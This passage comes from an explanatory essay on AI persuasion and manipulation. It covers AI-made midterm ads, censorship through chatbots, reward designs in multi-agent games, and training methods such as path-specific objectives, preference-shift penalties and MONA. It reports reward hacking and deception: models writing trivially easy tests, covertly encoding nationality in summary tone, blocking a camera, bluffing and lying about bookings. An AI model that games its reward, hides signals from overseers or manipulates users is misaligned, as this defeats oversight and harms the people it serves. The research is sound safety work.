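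### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Groups in the United States spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads.

These totals depend on who finds the ads and how. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, looked for disclaimers, news reports and visual signs of AI. In *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), it warns that it will have missed many ads, since no federal rule requires a disclaimer. By early September it had found 164 ads, which had cost just under $80 million. Spending on all political ads had already reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the project's *In House,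 Dems focus more on cost of living*, so the AI ads it had found made up less than 3% of the total.

Political ads use AI in very different ways. Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that some campaigns used it to replace stock footage of a handshake. But an ad for Ken Paxton, a Republican running for the Senate in Texas, showed a fake version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech he never gave. PolitiFact describes six more AI-made ads mocking Talarico, which the group Citizens for Sanity posted within several days.

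Campaigns seem to use AI mainly because it is convenient. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans said AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a survey that found 83% of political professionals used AI at work at least once a week. None of this shows that campaigns had agents trained to change votes. They mostly used AI to produce ordinary one-way advertising, and the reported spending was on showing the ads, which AI doesn't make cheaper.

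Nobody seems to have measured how many votes the ads changed. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) mentions a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake for his defeat, but a losing candidate is not a reliable judge of why he lost. The paper also cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to reduce trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of a particular candidate. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that an ad's false claims may influence voters even when they know AI made it, or that voters may stop believing anything.

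The ads could also backfire. In another survey that Greenwood describes, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something he never said. But people don't always punish what they disapprove of, and campaigns kept making such ads.

### Why mass persuasion usually disappoints

Measured effects may be lacking partly because political persuasion has usually been weak, and not only because there has been little research. Barnes, although worried about AI, notes that canvassing seems to have little effect and that only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. She also suggests that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, since people whom any stranger could persuade would have done badly. In Velez and colleagues' study, eight weeks of covert persuasion changed opinions about as little as campaign ads typically change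 how people rate a candidate.

The leading chatbots are far more persuasive than this when people are paid to talk to them, but a persuader first needs people's attention. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and only one in 10,000 asked for advice on how to vote. People who bring up politics also probably follow it closely, which tends to make their opinions harder to change.

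In a democracy, rival parties can respond to each other. If their chatbots are equally good, their efforts may largely cancel out, as Dafoe and colleagues suggested about coercive skills in general. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the contest would be even. Outrage and fear often spread faster online than careful arguments, and a campaign with scruples won't impersonate voters or exploit their weaknesses. The midterms also show that two parties with access to the same tools may not use them equally.

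An autocrat may not need to persuade anyone. In 2017, two chatbots in China made negative remarks about the Communist Party, and their makers took them down and modified them. Silencing a chatbot is much simpler than training it to win people over. Arresting a few organisers may likewise be an easier way to stop a protest than convincing a million people that they have nothing to protest about. AI could make this kind of repression easier too, because the police can use what people confide to a chatbot to find the organisers.

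Small effects can still matter when opinion is evenly divided. If 1% of voters switch sides, the gap between two candidates changes by 2 percentage points, enough to decide a close election. Kunievsky's elite prefers an even split for the same reason. A ruler who can shift opinion only slightly gains the most from doing so when the public is already split nearly 50-50.

### When people can't hear the other side

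Much of the sceptical case depends on people having alternatives. Participants in Velez and colleagues' study became less willing to keep using the chatbot that covertly argued with them, so a company that tried this could lose customers. A government that blocks foreign chatbots and controls domestic ones has less to fear because its citizens have no better alternative. They would also find it harder to notice a bias shared by every chatbot they could use.

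A monopoly can also let a state raise politics without waiting for people to ask, for example if it controls the tutor that every child must use. It may not need to argue, either. In Barnes's central scenario, between a pessimistic and an optimistic one, authoritarian states mostly keep chatbots away from controversial subjects, nudge people gently on minor ones and filter out dissent. This resembles Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who gets convictions by choosing what to investigate, except that the judge in their model knows how the investigation was designed, while a citizen may not know what the state has removed.

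Waight and colleagues explain why such governments may be able to influence even models they don't control. A government can coordinate what many outlets publish, censor the replies and make the articles free to read, while independent newspapers increasingly charge for access. More of the free text available for training may then favour the government.

It is uncertain whether a monopoly would make persuasive AI much more effective. The experiments with persuasive chatbots took place mainly in Britain and the United States, where participants could look up the other side afterwards. Effects that faded within months there might last longer where nobody is allowed to disagree. But people who know that the state controls their chatbots may trust them less. Barnes imagines a government launching an AI celebrity that praises the party so crudely that people laugh at it. Some outside information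 also gets in. In the countries with little press freedom that Waight and colleagues studied, questions asked in English tended to get less flattering answers about the government than the same questions in the local language.

Surveillance also creates a problem for a ruler who wants to train a persuader, because people who know the state is listening have good reason to hide what they think. If the training reward depends on the opinions they express, an agent could raise it by frightening them into professing loyalty, much as Williams and colleagues' model raised its ratings by lying about bookings. The ruler might be satisfied with professed loyalty for as long as people stayed afraid.

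## Can a reward for influence be combined with concern for those influenced?

The ruler's agent could frighten people into professing loyalty because its reward would depend on what they said, not on how they fared. A designer with better intentions could add people's welfare to the reward. The fair trustee in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game suggests that such a change can put the same tactics to better use.

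In simple games, an influencer that gives enough weight to its target's payoff has no reason to exploit the target. But a selfish target can still exploit the influencer. Someone also has to decide how large the weight should be and whose payoffs it should cover.

### A weight on the target's payoff

The simplest design gives the influencer

reward = its own payoff + w × the target's payoff

If w is 0, the influencer is selfish, and if w is 1, it maximises the sum of both payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3, whatever the other does. Cooperating therefore changes the influencer's reward by 3w − 1, so it is the better choice when w is above one third.

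The same threshold applies to exploitation over many rounds. The influencer that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained got 3.96 points per round and left its target with 0.10. With a weight w on the target's payoff, that result would be worth 3.96 + 0.10w to the influencer, while mutual cooperation would be worth 3 + 3w. Mutual cooperation is worth more when w is above about 0.33.

However, the target's own reward hasn't changed. A selfish target still gains a point by defecting, so in a single round it ends up with 4 points and the influencer with 0. If w is 1, the influencer's combined reward is then 4, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation.

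Over repeated rounds, the influencer could teach the target to cooperate by answering defection with defection. But concern for the target makes this punishment less rewarding. A selfish influencer gains a point by defecting against a defector, while one that places a weight of 1 on the target's reward loses 2 points, because the punishment hurts the target more than it helps the influencer. A patient agent might accept that loss to gain later cooperation, but an agent that learns by trial and error experiences the loss before any benefit.

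When Garcia Segura and colleagues considered paying their influencer the sum of both players' points, this favoured the lopsided outcome in which the influencer cooperates and the target defects. Paying it 6 points instead of 3 for mutual cooperation worked much better. The table, which gives the influencer's reward for each choice, shows why:

| Influencer's reward | Target cooperates: cooperate or defect | Target defects: cooperate or defect |
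|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 3 or **4** | 0 or **1** |
| Own payoff + half the target's | **4.5** or 4 | **2** or 1.5 |
| Sum of both payoffs | **6** or 4 | **4** or 2 |
| Own payoff, with 6 for mutual cooperation | **6** or 4 | 0 or **1** |

With the changed payoff, the influencer does best by copying the target, so it loses nothing by answering defection with defection. The two players reached 5.88 and 2.86 points per round this way, while two naive learners with the same payoffs got 1 each.

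This success came without any concern for the target, since the influencer's reward still included only its own points. The designers had chosen the best outcome in advance and attached a bonus to it. That is easy in a game with four outcomes, but nobody can list all the possible outcomes of a course of therapy or a year of shopping and mark the one that suits everyone.

Another remedy is to give both players a stake in each other's results. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) looks for the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while cooperation remains each player's best choice whatever the others do. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma keep a share s and hand over the rest. A player who cooperates then loses s and gains 3(1 − s), and so comes out ahead as long as s is below three quarters. Keeping three quarters of one's own points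 and receiving one quarter of the other's is equivalent to giving the other's points a weight of one third. Two companies could write such an exchange into their agents' rewards, but a designer can't change a person's rewards in this way.

The weight can also depend on the agent's results so far, as in Advantage Alignment. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives that method's formula for any number of agents. A weight that turns negative after bad results protects the agent from exploitation, but it is closer to reciprocity than to concern. For example, the agent might count a customer who returned a faulty product as someone who had treated it badly.

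### Rewarding help instead of change

The influence reward that Jaques and colleagues designed pays for any change in the target's behaviour, good or bad. At the end of their paper, they propose a kind of "empathy", in which an agent would work out what each of its actions does to another agent's value function, an estimate of the total reward that the other agent can expect from its current situation. They left the idea for future work. One way to write it is

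empathy reward = V(after the influencer's action) − average V(over the actions it might have taken)

where V is the target's expected reward.

In the wave example from the second section, the target goes right 90% of the time after a wave and 10% of the time otherwise, and the influencer is equally likely to wave or stand still. If an apple worth 1 point is on the right, a wave raises the target's expected reward from an average of 0.5 to 0.9, so the influencer earns 0.4. If a pit on the right takes away 1 point instead, the influencer earns −0.4 for waving and 0.4 for standing still. The original influence reward was 0.37 nats in all of these cases.

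Under the new formula, an agent in the prosecutor's position would be rewarded for the judge's accuracy, so it would choose the complete investigation. The influence reward, by contrast, slightly favoured the prosecutor's version.

V is hard to measure. If it stands for what the target expects to get, a false promise of an apple raises it just as well as a true one. Using what the target will actually get avoids this problem, but someone has to know what that is. A designer can often read a program's value function directly, but would have to guess a person's from her behaviour, which an influencer may be able to change.

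### Giving the target more control

A designer who doesn't know what the target wants could reward the influencer for widening the target's options. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* measures these options by *empowerment*:

empowerment = max I(sequence of actions; later state)

I is the mutual information between what an agent does and where it ends up. The maximum is over every way the agent could vary its actions. If an agent can reliably reach any one of eight situations, its empowerment is ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. If it is locked in a box and can reach only one, its empowerment is zero. Jaques and colleagues' formula could reward an agent for locking another agent in the box, but an agent that maximised the other's empowerment would always prefer to open it.

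The designer chooses whose empowerment each agent maximises:

- *egoistic*: choose the action that leads to the highest empowerment for oneself
- *altruistic*: choose the action that leads to the highest empowerment for another named agent

The paper tests both rules on two simulated pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge and an elastic tendon joining their tips. An upright pendulum has more control over its angle. When both agents were egoistic and one had a much stronger motor, the stronger one tended to swing upright and hold the other down. When one agent served the other, the served agent could stand up with a much wider range of motor strengths, including some too weak for it to stand up when both were egoistic.

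In a second test, 99 members of a simulated flock served a single leader. The leader gained control over its direction, but the others lost control over theirs. They lined up with one another while the leader flew the opposite way. The altruistic rule protects only the agent it is designed to serve, and everyone else can end up worse off.

These agents computed empowerment from the equations that govern pendulums and flocks, and no such equations exist for a person's life. People also do not always want more control. In the first section, Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for junk food. Refusing would take an option away from her and so lower an empowerment reward.

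### Paying the target

People often influence one another by paying, which at least gives the other side something. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built agents that learn whom to pay and for what. The target's reward becomes

target's reward = payoff from the game + incentives from the other agents

The target learns from this total. The influencer then adjusts its incentives to maximise

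influencer's own payoff after the target has learned − α × incentives paid

where α sets how much the payments cost it. The influencer has to wait for the target to learn because a payment rarely changes what the target does straight away. When Yang and colleagues instead gave ordinary learners an extra action for handing out rewards, the results were much less reliable.

In one game, an agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if another agent gives up 1 point to pull a lever. Ordinary learners never managed this. With learned incentives, one agent rewarded the other for pulling the lever, and their combined score came close to the maximum of 9 points. In a two-player version of *Cleanup*, one agent specialised in cleaning the river, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

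The influencer's formula doesn't include the target's welfare, which matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Yang and colleagues used the same version of the game as Foerster and colleagues, in which two defectors lose 2 points each and a lone cooperator loses 3. Two agents with learned incentives ended up cooperating. But when one of them played against an ordinary learner, it defected and rewarded the learner for cooperating. Their combined loss from the game was close to 3 points per round, and the learner bore all of it.

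The learner loses 3 points if it cooperates with a defector and 2 if it defects too, so a reward of just over 1 point is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. The learner then does barely better than it would have under mutual defection. The influencer gives up about 1 point to avoid losing 2, so it keeps nearly all of the gain.

Yang and colleagues' agents could not refuse incentives the way a person can turn down a bad offer. The incentives were also added directly to the reward that the target learned from, which is more like changing what someone wants than offering her money. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) describes how an agent in *Harvest* could abuse this by rewarding the others for not exploring and keeping most of the apples for itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preventing such misuse is an open problem. Letting targets refuse incentives, perhaps based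 on the giver's reputation, would be an obvious start.

### Planners that serve a group

Some researchers have trained the influencer only to serve a group, with no payoff of its own. *Deep mechanism design*, an overview of this work, describes planners that use incentives or penalties to encourage people to cooperate. Two experiments tested such planners on people playing for real money.

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner that influenced who interacted with whom. Groups of 16 people, linked in a network, played 15 rounds of a game in which cooperating cost a player 5 cents for each neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After every round, the planner recommended making or breaking links, and players could accept or refuse. The planner was trained on simulated players fitted to earlier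 human games, and its reward combined the players' earnings with a measure of the quality of its recommendations.

Across all the groups, about 70% of choices were cooperative in the first round. These are the rates in the last round:

| How the links changed | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| No changes | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 57.0% |
| Separating cooperators from defectors | 61.2% |
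| Trained planner | 77.7% |

The trained planner moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, whereas earlier researchers had mostly tried to isolate defectors. It linked many defectors to cooperators early on, became more protective of cooperators later, and nearly always suggested breaking links between two defectors. Under this planner, defectors on average never earned less than cooperators, so people can't have started cooperating just because it paid better. McKee and colleagues suspect that fairness and conformity played a part.

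The researchers then wrote down the planner's tactics as a simple rule based on the round and the players' last choices. The rule recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last. With new groups, it worked about as well as the trained planner. Two other planners created a similar or larger number of links without regard to how people had played, and cooperation fell. The trained planner's success therefore came from how it treated defectors, not just from giving people more neighbours.

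Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a planner to share out a common resource. Four players started with a pool of 200 units. In each round the planner divided some or all of the pool between them, and each player chose how much to give back. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, though the pool could never exceed 200. The planner's reward was the total that all the players kept over the whole game:

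planner's reward = Σ (units given to each player − units the player returned)

The sum covered every player and every round, so the planner gained nothing by letting people empty the pool early. Like McKee and colleagues' planner, it was trained on simulated people.

The researchers compared it with fixed rules. When everybody received an equal share, people kept too much and the pool usually ran out. When shares were proportional to what each player had last returned, the pool lasted longer, but anyone who returned nothing was permanently shut out. No game under the proportional rule ended with all four players still taking part.

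The trained planner produced about two and a half times as much for the players as the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules, and left them with more equal totals. When a player returned nothing, it typically gave them no units for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. It shared more equally when the pool was full. Even so, only about 36% of its games lasted all 40 rounds with every player still included, not far above the 30% for a mixture of the equal and proportional rules.

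Koster and colleagues also turned their planner's behaviour into a simple rule, in which the fraction of the pool shared equally is

(pool ÷ 200)²²

and the rest goes to players in proportion to what they returned. With 180 units in the pool, only about 10% is shared equally. With 194 units, about half is. In a direct comparison, the rule earned players about as much as the trained planner and left them more equal. A retrained planner then earned slightly more than the rule, again with less equality.

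Players clearly preferred the rule to both trained planners. They found it fairer and easier to understand, thought it encouraged cooperation more, and would rather have played with it again. But the comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers explained to players how the rule worked, while they told those with a trained planner only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The explanation may have affected players' preferences as much as the rule itself did.

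In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row, and the players' earnings rose from game to game with the retrained planner and fell with the proportional rule. The students in the trivia experiment, by contrast, gradually stopped following an assistant that lied to them. This difference is encouraging, because it means that influence that serves people may remain more effective than deception once they know it well.

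Even good influence can fade. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people managing a shared resource a default amount to take. People took less when the default was low and more when it was high, but both effects were temporary, and the effect of the low default wore off sooner. A planner that keeps responding to people probably has a better chance of a lasting effect than a fixed nudge.

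### Who sets the weight?

The planners in these experiments had no interests of their own to balance against the players'. A company does, so it would need to choose a weight, and no single weight works in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, w has to be above one third for cooperation to be the influencer's best choice. In McKee and colleagues' network game, where cooperating takes from a player half of what it gives to others, it would have to be above one half. An agent with a weight of 0.4 would cooperate in the first game and defect in the second.

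A fixed weight on the user's interests also means that a large enough commission can outweigh them. Suppose a booking assistant's reward is the company's commission minus w times the user's loss, and a sponsored flight costs the user £100 more than an equally good one. If w is 0.3, the assistant won't recommend the flight for a £20 commission, because 20 − 30 is negative, but it will if the airline raises the commission to £40. With a higher weight, the airline would have to offer more, but the company chooses the weight and would lose more commissions by raising it.

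The units matter just as much. Commissions and fares are both in pounds, but a developer who wanted to include a user's health or free time would first have to convert them into a score. Halving that score has the same effect as halving w, and few outsiders would notice.

### Whose welfare counts?

An influencer that cares about its target may still harm other people. Innocent defendants suffer from the prosecutor's investigation, and writers lose sales when a chatbot plays down their books. Neither group is the target, so giving weight to the target's payoff does not account for harm to them.

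Adding up everyone's payoffs includes the people being influenced but can hide who gains and who loses, as it did when Garcia Segura and colleagues' influencer exploited its target. In a large group, a small gain for each of a million people can outweigh a serious harm to one of them. A designer could give more weight to the worst off or penalise inequality, but each choice leads to a different planner. For example, Koster and colleagues' retrained planner produced more in total than their simple rule but shared it less equally.

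Participants preferred the rule even though they earned slightly more with the planner, which had been retrained to maximise the money they kept. This also shows how a well-meant objective can miss what people want. A planner that kept pursuing higher earnings against players' wishes would be *paternalistic*, meaning that it would override their choices for their supposed good. More training would not correct this, because the planner already did better than the rule on the objective it was trained for.

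A good objective doesn't rule out manipulation either. Training selected the planners' tactics because those tactics raised the group's earnings, whether or not they gave players a good reason to cooperate. By Klenk's definition, this could be careless influence even when everyone benefits. McKee and colleagues reduced the problem by letting players refuse each recommendation. They suggest that people could also be allowed to leave such a system altogether, and that affected communities should have a say in how it works. The players in Koster and colleagues' study had less freedom, since they couldn't reject the planner or get the resource from anyone else.

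### When the owner changes the goal

Whoever owns an influencer can also change its reward later. In the weighted design, setting w to 0 makes the agent selfish again. In the prisoner's dilemma with language models, the cooperative and exploitative versions differed by only one number in the payoff table, although Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a separate influencer for each. They acknowledge that the same techniques can serve either purpose.

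Much of what a pro-social agent needs would also be useful to a selfish one. Koster and colleagues' simulated players accurately predicted how real people would respond to rules the simulation had never seen, which helped the researchers find a way to keep the shared pool full. An owner could use the same simulation to find out how little people would accept and still contribute. Chelărescu raises a similar concern that planners that hand out rewards and punishments are safe only if they are benevolent.

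None of these experiments took an agent trained to benefit people and retrained it to exploit them, so they don't show how much effort the first round of training would save. It may save little, because researchers have trained agents to influence others selfishly from scratch without much difficulty, and an owner with bad intentions doesn't need to start with one trained to benefit people.

An owner who removes the pro-social term from a helpful agent's reward may gain more from the trust the agent has earned than from its skills. The selfish trustee in Dezfouli and colleagues' game had to give money away in early rounds before people would invest enough for it to exploit. An assistant that had served its users well for years would already have their trust when its owner removed the term.

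The simple rules offer some protection against this. A player who knows Koster and colleagues' formula can check whether she received the share it specifies, so she could notice if somebody changed it. If she knows only that a neural network is meant to make everyone as much money as possible, she would find a change in its objective much harder to detect.

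## Can the incentive to manipulate be taken out of training?

An agent can become manipulative even if its reward is well-meant and its owner never changes it, because an agent rewarded for satisfying someone can gain by changing what she wants. For example, a music service could learn a listener's unusual tastes, or it could steer her towards the kind of song it has most of. Its records would show a satisfied listener in both cases.

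Researchers have proposed several ways to stop training from rewarding an agent for changing what people want. Each works in some simple settings but also blocks some useful influence or lets some harmful influence through.

### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, who gave the example of Alice and her diet, built a mathematical framework for this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed formula gives the reward for every action. In their framework, the reward also depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ, so the designer has to decide which of the person's states to use when evaluating those actions.

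In one of their examples, a recommender can show a man called Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Bob would currently rate each video at −100. But a single one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate each at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone is worth 0 to either version of Bob, and that the recommender makes five choices:

| Who judges | Score for five conspiracy videos | Best choice |
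|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | Show them |
| Bob as he is at the end | 5 × 100 = 500 | Show them |
| Bob as he was at the start | 5 × −100 = −500 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he would have been without the recommender | 5 × −100 = −500 | Leave him alone |

Recommenders trained to get clicks over a long period come closest to using Bob's *current* preferences, since each click reflects what he wants at that moment. Changing his preferences loses 100 points if the recommender makes only one choice, breaks even with two and gains points with three or more. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which an agent can permanently change someone's preferences. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best the agent could get without it, the agent earns more by making the change over a long enough horizon.

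Judging by *final* preferences permits even more influence, because a single video is enough to make Bob approve of having seen it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. People rate a reply after reading it, so it may already have flattered or misled them.

Judging by *initial* preferences protects Bob only if he starts out disliking conspiracies. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him the videos, and if he lost interest, it would try to convert him back. An agent judged by initial preferences can also be led to change the person it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant judged by that ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him at it,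 however unhappy he was.

Using the preferences someone would have had without the system at least allows her to change her mind. But it gives the agent no credit for helping her change in ways she wouldn't have managed alone, which is often the point of therapy. It can also fail the unhappy poet, if he would have kept his ambition without the system.

A designer could instead forbid the agent to alter the natural course of someone's preferences. In most of the examples that Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider, this rule would prevent the agent from doing anything. The designer could also choose one version of the person as the judge, but would need to know which version is the right one.

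They also propose their own rule. The agent may act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no agent. Among the policies that pass this test, it must choose one that it couldn't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This allows influence that all the versions welcome. But the two Bobs disagree about conspiracy videos, so the agent would leave Bob alone.

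That seems right for Bob, but the same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, and there the influence can seem desirable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that, for this reason, the mathematics can't always distinguish good influence from bad.

### Cutting the path through preferences

Some researchers try to avoid deciding which preferences are best by removing the agent's reason to change them. They use causal influence diagrams, a formal version of the diagrams in the first section that trace paths from an agent's actions to its reward. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it is trained to maximise, and other shapes for everything else that matters. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. Its diagram has two paths:

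- posts → clicks
- posts → user's opinions → clicks

They prove that an agent making a single decision can have an incentive to control a variable only if such a path runs through that variable. The second path runs through the user's opinions, so the recommender may have an incentive to change them. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender acted on such an incentive. It learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that it could get clicks more consistently by catering to their polarised views.

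Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training the agent as if the path through the user's opinions did not exist. They call something like a person's opinions a *delicate state*, meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for and that deliberate influence could easily harm it. If a is the agent's action and Z is the delicate state, ordinary training maximises

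expected reward, given a and the Z that results from a

The path-specific objective replaces this with

expected reward, given a and the Z that would have resulted from a default action

The default might be to show random posts. The recommender can still earn reward by finding posts that suit the user's opinions, but it earns nothing extra by changing those opinions.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10 points.

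Here the person's position is the delicate state. If the default is that the person stays on the path, training gives the short way a value of 0 even after a push, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. It can respond to changes in the delicate state but has no reason to cause them. A penalty of 11 points for pushing would also have worked, but nobody can list every harmful way to change someone's opinions and set a penalty for each.

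To use the method, the designer has to draw the diagram correctly, decide what counts as delicate, and measure it, and beliefs are hard to measure. *Discovering Agents* (2022) sets out a way to find the diagram by changing one part of a system at a time and seeing what responds, but the result is guaranteed to be correct only if agents always adapt optimally.

The designer must also estimate what the person's opinions would have been after the default action. The designer generally can't learn this from experiments, so a simulation or further assumptions are needed. A rough solution is to assume her opinions would have stayed the same. Such estimates have the same problems as judging by initial or natural preferences, including the problem of the unhappy poet.

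Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, used two small games to test training that ignores an agent's effect on others. In one, a defender who is usually strong but sometimes weak can stand firm or retreat, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its strength (standing firm if strong, retreating if weak). A weak defender therefore gets 1 point if it retreats and is attacked, but 2 if it bluffs by standing firm and avoids the attack. Ordinary training taught the defender to bluff, while training that ignored its effect on the attacker made it honest. However, this kind of training also removes influence that people need.

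In the other game, an agent knows a number that its partner has to guess. It usually scores when the partner guesses correctly, but occasionally it can score more by misleading the partner. Influencing the guess is its only way to score, so when Sahbane and colleagues cut that path, the agent learned nothing. A path-specific objective could also prevent an AI tutor from learning anything.

Sahbane and colleagues had more success with a "shield", a program that checks each new policy for deception during training and rejects the policy if it finds any. The shield produced the best honest policy in both games. But it tested every possible situation, which would be impossible in an ordinary conversation, and it had to start from a policy already known to be safe.

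### Penalising preference shifts

A designer can also leave the path in place and reduce the reward when preferences shift. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They generated 10,000 records, each showing a user making ten choices from lists of recommended items, and trained a neural network on most of the records to infer users' preferences from their choices. This let them simulate how a new recommender would change those preferences before anyone used it.

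They defined a *natural* shift as the way someone's preferences would change if she had full access to everything available and no recommender narrowed her choice. Nobody can observe that, so they approximated it with a recommender that chose at random. They then trained new recommenders to maximise the sum of three ratings of whatever the user chose:

reward = rating by current preferences + rating by initial preferences + rating by natural preferences

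Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, each further video would score 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, so converting him would never be worthwhile. But this depends on the weights. If the initial and natural ratings each had a weight of only 0.4, each further video would score 100 − 40 − 40 = 20, and converting him would again be worthwhile over a long enough period.

The table shows average totals per simulated user:

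| Training | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| One step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

The recommender got the most engagement with a long horizon and no penalty, but it did so by shifting users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original preferences, users would have got nothing from what they ended up choosing. The penalty largely prevented this but lowered engagement by 30%, which would matter to a business that depends on engagement.

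The ratings in the last two columns improved partly because training directly rewarded them. A harder test was to train the recommender only on the network's imitation of the users, then try it on the simulated users themselves. The three ratings summed to 15.52, only slightly below the 16.05 from training on the simulated users directly. But the imitation underestimated how badly the unpenalised recommender did, giving it a sum of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

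Carroll, Dragan and colleagues designed their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they assumed they knew how preferences turn into choices. Real users would be harder to model. A random feed is also a strange standard for what is natural, since people usually discover things through friends, teachers and critics. The method might count it as a problem if a recommender led a listener to love opera. The researchers accept that it will penalise some harmless recommenders.

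### Looking only one step ahead

An agent trained to maximise only its next reward has no incentive to convert Bob, because doing so loses points on the first video and gains them only later. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that a short-sighted recommender will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, while a far-sighted one may not. A short-sighted tutor would also have no incentive to set a hard exercise that annoys a pupil today and helps her next month.

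Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a Google DeepMind method that tries to restore foresight without a long horizon. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action earns

reward = immediate reward + approval

and training ignores everything the agent earns afterwards. The approval comes from an overseer, who predicts how useful the action will be later. An overseer who understands teaching can approve of the hard exercise, and one who understands clickbait can mark it down. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

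The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a large language model, on two tasks, each with two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, and then bad programs that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, more thorough tests.

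In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to covertly signal nationality through the tone of its summary. For example, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not do this.

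The slanted summaries resemble manipulation because they use tone to steer a later decision. They returned when the researchers stopped asking an overseer to predict how useful a summary would be and instead based approval on the loan decision a frozen model made after reading it. The model in training then learned to write whatever swayed the frozen one. A company that approved its chatbot's replies based on users' reactions could lose MONA's protection in the same way.

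MONA also doesn't prevent manipulation that works in a single step. Flattery or a false claim to have booked a table can earn a good rating immediately. The agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful its action will be. An agent trained with MONA also can't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand, such as the surprising move that helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at Go. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought closer monitoring would be enough.

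It may also be hard to get approval that is good enough. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a simple game from the original research in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by first blocking a camera. These are the shares of games in which the agent cheated or did as intended:

| Training | Cheated | Did as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
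| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with approval learned from examples | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two results come from data released with MONA, and the last is the best result from Heath's own much shorter training runs. With learned approval, the agent usually failed to do anything useful. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

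### Other people's assistants

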